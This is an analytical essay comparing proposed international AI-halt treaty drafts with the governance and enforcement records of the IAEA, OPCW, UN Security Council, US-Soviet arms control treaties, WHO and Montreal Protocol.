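MIRI writes that its fifteen-member Executive Council emulates "the NPT's Board of Governors", and Scher and colleagues repeat the phrase for their council of two. The 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has no board. The Board of Governors belongs to the IAEA, which was founded in 1957 and later began inspecting the NPT's members. MIRI gives the right dates in a footnote, so this is probably a slip. The comparison is harder to defend in Scher and colleagues' November version, because a board of 35 states that decides by majority has little in common with two governments that must agree.

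Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium. It also designates the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten. The agency's General Conference then elects another 22 members, mostly by regional quota. The Statute reserves no seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. MIRI's draft reserves five for them because they were also the NPT's original nuclear-weapon states, and the NPT would probably have failed without them. That reasoning supports including the countries that lead in a technology, but the leaders in AI are not the same five countries. If an AI treaty copied the Statute's test, the United States and China would qualify easily, and the Netherlands and South Korea would have a strong claim because of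 their chip industries. Russia might not qualify, in which case it would have to win an elected seat.

MIRI also quotes the IAEA Statute's phrase about the "most advanced" member in each region as a precedent for the ten elected seats in its draft, but misattributes the phrase to the NPT. The phrase applies to designated seats, not elected ones, so the regional quotas in the Statute's next paragraph would have been a better precedent.

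*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) describes how governments have argued over these seats since the 1950s. Israel complained that no other major organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a new colonial situation. Belgium, then one of the main uranium producers, argued that the agency couldn't exist without the producers and owed them seats as of right. Governments would probably make the same arguments about the council in MIRI's November draft, with Brazil taking India's position and the Netherlands taking Belgium's.

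The IAEA's history offers some support for starting negotiations with two rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union first held quiet talks with each other, and a working group of twelve states later agreed on a Board of 23. In 1956, 86 states met in New York to discuss the result. But neither superpower had to give up its own nuclear weapons to create the agency, so they gave up much less than they would in an AI halt.

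The IAEA's record also suggests that an AI treaty should get its council right the first time. Mayhew reports that a 1999 amendment on the Board's composition had still not taken effect in 2026. The Statute requires two-thirds of all members to accept an amendment. MIRI's September treaty generally requires every party to accept one, so an unpopular council could last even longer.

MIRI copies the Board's voting rules accurately. Each member has one vote, two-thirds of the members make a quorum, and most decisions need a majority of those present and voting. The Board can therefore reach a decision even when many governments abstain. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check its nuclear material. If the motion had needed two-thirds of all members, it would have failed by five votes.

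### What the Board can do about a violation

When IAEA inspectors report a violation, the Board must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and must report it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

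The IAEA Board of Governors cannot shut down a reactor. The MIRI drafts go further and would let their councils require a state to give up AI hardware, wherever it came from.

North Korea shows how little the IAEA's Board can do when a state refuses an inspection. MIRI says that the IAEA "required a special inspection" of undeclared plutonium production there after receiving intelligence, and cites this as a precedent for using states' own intelligence. The case does support that use, because American satellite photographs helped persuade the Board to back the request in February 1993. But MIRI's note omits that the inspection never took place, because North Korea refused it and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea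 suspended its withdrawal that June, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The Board found a violation about seven weeks after the Director General requested the inspection. That was quick by diplomatic standards, but the 15-day training run in the earlier examples would have finished more than a month earlier.

The drafts could also have borrowed the Statute's protections for staff. IAEA officials may not take instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them; the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Article III of the MIRI drafts has no such rule, although one would partly address the worry that a Director-General might be reluctant to pause an American or Chinese training run. Under both older treaties, a member that falls two years behind on its contributions normally loses its vote. This discourages governments from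 withholding money to apply pressure, but it would work badly on a council of two, because suspending one member's vote would leave only one voter.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The September draft takes its three organs, and their names, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Article VIII* of that convention sets up a Conference of all the parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. The draft gives its council more power than the OPCW's council has. For example, the OPCW's Conference appoints the Director-General on the council's recommendation, while in the MIRI drafts the council chooses alone.

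The difference matters most when a state breaks the rules. Under Article XII of the Convention, the Conference can suspend the state's rights and recommend collective measures to the other parties. The Executive Council can ask the state to correct the violation by a deadline and recommend that the Conference act. UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as a clear division of responsibilities. MIRI mistakenly says that Article XII lets the council recommend remedies, including sanctions. It is closer to right about the UN, since Article VIII lets the council take cases of "particular gravity and urgency" directly to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

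MIRI might have had a good reason to depart from the Chemical Weapons Convention here. The OPCW has 193 member states, and a special session of its Conference can take up to 30 days to convene, twice the length of the example run, while a council can meet sooner. But that is a reason to change the OPCW's arrangement, so the Convention isn't a precedent for MIRI's version.

MIRI's voting rule combines parts of two institutions' rules. The September council must seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a simple majority of those voting. The 24-hour delay comes from the OPCW's Conference, which then needs a two-thirds majority, and the simple majority comes from the IAEA. The OPCW's Executive Council is stricter than either. Its decisions on substance need two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

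According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, the council has generally worked by consensus in practice. An AI council might prefer consensus too, but it would have less time to reach it. The OPCW's rules of procedure normally require at least 72 hours' notice for an unscheduled council meeting. The September draft has no notice period. If the AI council adopted the OPCW's 72-hour minimum, about 3,900 H100s could reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP before the meeting opened, on MIRI's assumptions about their speed.

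MIRI was more careful in borrowing the deadline for answering a complaint, which it cut from the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days to five. The Convention's next steps are much slower. Under Article IX, a state that gets an unsatisfactory answer can ask for another, with help from a group of experts, and can ask for a special session of the Conference if its concern remains after 60 days. The MIRI drafts sensibly leave these steps out.

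The MIRI drafts adopt a weaker version of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections. An OPCW inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The MIRI drafts instead require council approval for an inspection and let the accused vote. No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so the OPCW's rule has little practical record.

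The September draft's amendment rules also come from the Convention, although MIRI credits the NPT in its commentary. Article XV of the Convention likewise requires a third of the parties to support considering an amendment, and lets a single negative vote defeat it. It also lets a change pass if the council recommends it and nobody objects within 90 days. But the Convention reserves this procedure for administrative and technical changes, while MIRI would allow it for amendments to the main treaty.

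MIRI also leaves out part of the NPT's amendment rule. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, as MIRI says, but that majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board, so each of them has a veto.

### Syria and the limits of losing a vote

Syria is the clearest test of the OPCW's penalties. In July 2020, after investigators blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks in 2017, the Executive Council gave the government 90 days to comply. HSToday reports that the council promised to recommend action under Article XII if it did not. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, with 87 states in favour, 15 against and 34 abstaining. Russia opposed the suspension but had no veto. The OPCW prefers consensus but allows a two-thirds vote when members can't agree, according to The Trench, a site on chemical and biological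 disarmament.

Syria was the first member to have its voting rights suspended by the OPCW, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The council restored them in July 2026, after rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad and the new government had begun to cooperate. Two months earlier, the OPCW had announced that sites newly opened to inspectors contained dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets from Assad's time.

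Suspending Syria's vote didn't persuade Assad to give up his chemical weapons. It showed that a large organisation could punish a member over a great power's objections, but the suspension came nine months after the council set its deadline and took away little that Assad needed. A government close to building a very powerful AI would probably accept the loss of its vote too. The chip cutoff threatened in the MIRI drafts would hurt more, but it would also work slowly.

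### The Security Council without its veto

MIRI says it modelled the council in its September draft on the IAEA's Board, but the membership looks much more like that of the UN Security Council. Both councils have five permanent members and ten elected ones on staggered two-year terms.

MIRI's draft drops both the supermajority requirement and the veto used in the Security Council. A Council resolution on substance needs a supermajority of nine votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, although by long practice an abstention doesn't count as a veto. Forethought notes that the permanent members insisted on the veto while everyone else insisted on the supermajority. Under MIRI's draft, the great powers lose their protection against the majority, and smaller countries lose the rule that stops a handful of votes from deciding a matter when attendance is poor.

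Suppose the September council votes on whether to keep a lower compute cap. Nine members support it, three oppose it, including the United States, and three abstain. Under the IAEA's rule, which MIRI copied, the cap would stay in force by nine votes to three. Under the rule of the OPCW's council, keeping the cap would take ten of the fifteen votes, so it would expire. Nine votes would be enough in the Security Council, but the American veto would defeat the proposal. Of the three rules, MIRI chose the one that makes a halt easiest to keep, and a government that feared being outvoted could cite the other two as precedents for a stricter one.

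Unlike the other two institutions, the Security Council can give orders that bind every UN member when it finds a threat to international peace, a power it holds under the UN Charter. In July 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment and reprocessing, including research and development, and asked the IAEA to verify the suspension. This may be the closest precedent for an AI halt order, since it applied to a particular state's technical work and called for outside verification.

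The order also came slowly, about ten months after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. The Board did not report the case to the Security Council until February 2006. Iran ignored the order, and the Council added sanctions that December and tightened them over the next four years. By the time Iran accepted limits in 2015, it had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000.

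An AI treaty could send urgent cases to the Security Council, as Miotti's draft does. The veto would probably prevent an order against the United States or China. But an order against a state without a veto, such as Brazil, would carry more legal weight than a finding by MIRI's councils, because the order would also bind states outside the treaty.

### Arms control between two rivals

Treaties between Washington and Moscow are better precedents for the November agreement than the IAEA is. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), which limited long-range weapons. Each side checked the other's compliance through inspections and its own satellites, without an international agency.

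The INF Treaty led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy almost 2,700 missiles in about three years. It also let inspectors spend thirteen years monitoring the gates of a former missile factory, where they could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them but could not enter the factory. Inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I, and each side shared nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. MIRI suggests that data centres could report on their workloads in a similar way.

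Bilateral treaties can also deadlock when one side believes the other is cheating. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty. The treaty's joint commission for disputes could do nothing without both sides' consent, and after five years of argument the United States withdrew. A council of two under the November agreement could reach the same deadlock, and developers could complete many training runs in five years.

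MIRI and Scher and colleagues list START II among their examples, but that treaty never entered into force. New START, the last of the series, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. This history shows that mutual verification depends on both governments continuing to want the treaty, though it doesn't prove that verification fails. Scher and colleagues can't assume that governments will keep wanting their agreement for the decades it might need to last.

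The November agreement also differs from the INF Treaty in who has to obey. That treaty limited the missiles of the United States and the Soviet Union and gave them no authority over countries outside it, such as Brazil. The November agreement would let the United States and China veto the rules for everyone else and place inspectors at other countries' training facilities. The NPT, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely shaped, is a closer precedent, but it left inspections to the IAEA.

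MIRI cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, as a precedent for its compute cap. As MIRI says, numerical limits prevent some disputes over definitions, but this one led to a long dispute over measurement. Seismologists had to estimate the size of an explosion from a distance, the two sides distrusted each other's figures, and the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990. The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because nobody could predict a test's yield exactly.

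A compute cap should be easier to comply with than a limit on the size of nuclear tests in one respect, since a developer can plan the number of operations in advance and stop at the limit. An outsider estimating a hidden run from a building's electricity use would face much the same problem as the seismologists who estimated the size of nuclear tests. The MIRI drafts make no allowance for small mistakes, even though they presume that an unlawful run aims at superintelligence, and that presumption makes a mistake more dangerous than an oversized nuclear test was.

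The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is an older precedent for setting MIRI's cap below what developers already do. It limited the size of fleets and named the warships each country had to scrap. MIRI's cap is milder, because people could keep their existing models. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

### What enforcement achieved in Iraq and Iran

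MIRI cites Iraq and Iran as precedents for Protective Actions. Its account of Iraq begins after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons. The IAEA was in charge of the nuclear inspections, while UNSCOM dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles and assisted the IAEA. MIRI, however, presents UNSCOM as a response to Iraq's nuclear violations.

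The inspectors in Iraq destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and dismantled what remained of the nuclear programme, but they had unusual powers because Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions. In December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed inspections, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. MIRI describes the campaign as an attempt to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned stockpiles in 1991, so there was much less to bomb than the attackers believed. The inspectors left just before the attack and didn't return for almost four years, which helped the mistaken intelligence behind the 2003 invasion go unchallenged.

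This precedent supports intrusive inspections, but it is awkward for MIRI because inspectors lost access after the bombing, as they did at Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

Sabotage and bombing delayed Iran's nuclear program. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. The 2015 nuclear deal achieved more while it lasted. Iran shipped out about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium and removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, which lengthened the time it would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year.

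MIRI also concludes from the deal that gathering equipment at a few sites makes it easier to strike. It says that Iran agreed to keep its working enrichment centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, and that both sites were attacked in June 2025. In fact, the deal allowed uranium enrichment only at Natanz, while about a thousand centrifuges stayed at Fordow for other purposes. The general point still stands, and a state asked to move its chips to declared sites may reasonably see the register as a list of targets.

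A delay of a year or two might be more useful in AI than it was in Iran, if researchers used the time to learn how to control advanced models. It might also be harder to achieve, because a company with a backup of a partly trained model could resume as soon as it found other chips, whereas Iran had to rebuild its centrifuges after Stuxnet.

### Which bodies can order a state to stop

Of the international bodies in the table, only the Security Council can order a particular state to stop a particular activity. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the Montreal Protocol (the 1987 ozone treaty), in the last two rows, have procedures that avoid some of the delays described above.

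| Body | Vote required | Strongest measure against a state's activity |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | Majority of those voting | Call for a remedy, cut off assistance and report the state to the UN |
| OPCW Executive Council | Two-thirds of all 41 members | Request a remedy by a deadline and report urgent cases to the UN |
| OPCW Conference | Two-thirds of those voting | Suspend the state's rights and recommend collective measures |
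| UN Security Council | Nine of fifteen, with no veto | Order the activity to stop, impose sanctions or authorise force |
| INF and START commissions | Both sides must agree | None without the state's consent |
| WHO Director-General | None | Declare an emergency and recommend a response |
| Meeting of the parties to the Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds of those voting, with a majority of both developing and developed countries | Tighten a limit that binds every party |

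Both MIRI drafts let their experts pause a run without a vote. This power is new at the international level, but it has precedents inside countries. MIRI mentions that American slaughterhouses can't operate unless government inspectors are present, which resembles the November draft's rule that a monitored run can't begin without inspectors' written approval. But slaughterhouse inspectors work for a government that can send in the police, while an international inspector would have to rely on the host country.

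The WHO's Director-General can act almost as fast as the Director-General in the MIRI drafts. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General consults the affected country and a committee of experts, then decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The country can't veto the decision, and the committee's advice isn't binding. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it. The declaration comes with temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

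Governments tolerate this much discretion partly because they can ignore the recommendations. When the WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 in January 2020, it advised against restrictions on travel and trade, and many countries imposed them anyway. An AI version could warn about a dangerous training run within a day or two, but it couldn't stop the run. It would be much stronger if national laws allowed or required a minister to suspend training after such a declaration. ControlAI's British bill, for example, could treat the declaration as sufficient grounds for an emergency direction.

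Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without formally amending it. They try for consensus first. If that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The change then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification. In 2007 the parties used this procedure to agree to phase out hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants, ten years earlier than planned.

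The same procedure could lower a compute cap. The two groups might be countries with advanced AI industries and countries without them, so that neither could impose a limit on the other. But a proposal must circulate for six months before the meeting, and the change normally takes effect six months after the parties receive official notice. If better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given ability tenfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a cap that was right when proposed would be about ten times too high when it took effect. The procedure would suit a scheduled reduction, combined with a temporary emergency power that could be used during the wait.

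None of the AI drafts appears to use either procedure. MIRI mentions the Montreal Protocol only because Congress changed American law to comply with it. The thirty-day emergency power in the MIRI drafts, like the WHO's, lets one official act before governments vote. But the MIRI power is binding, and the drafts cite no precedent for that.
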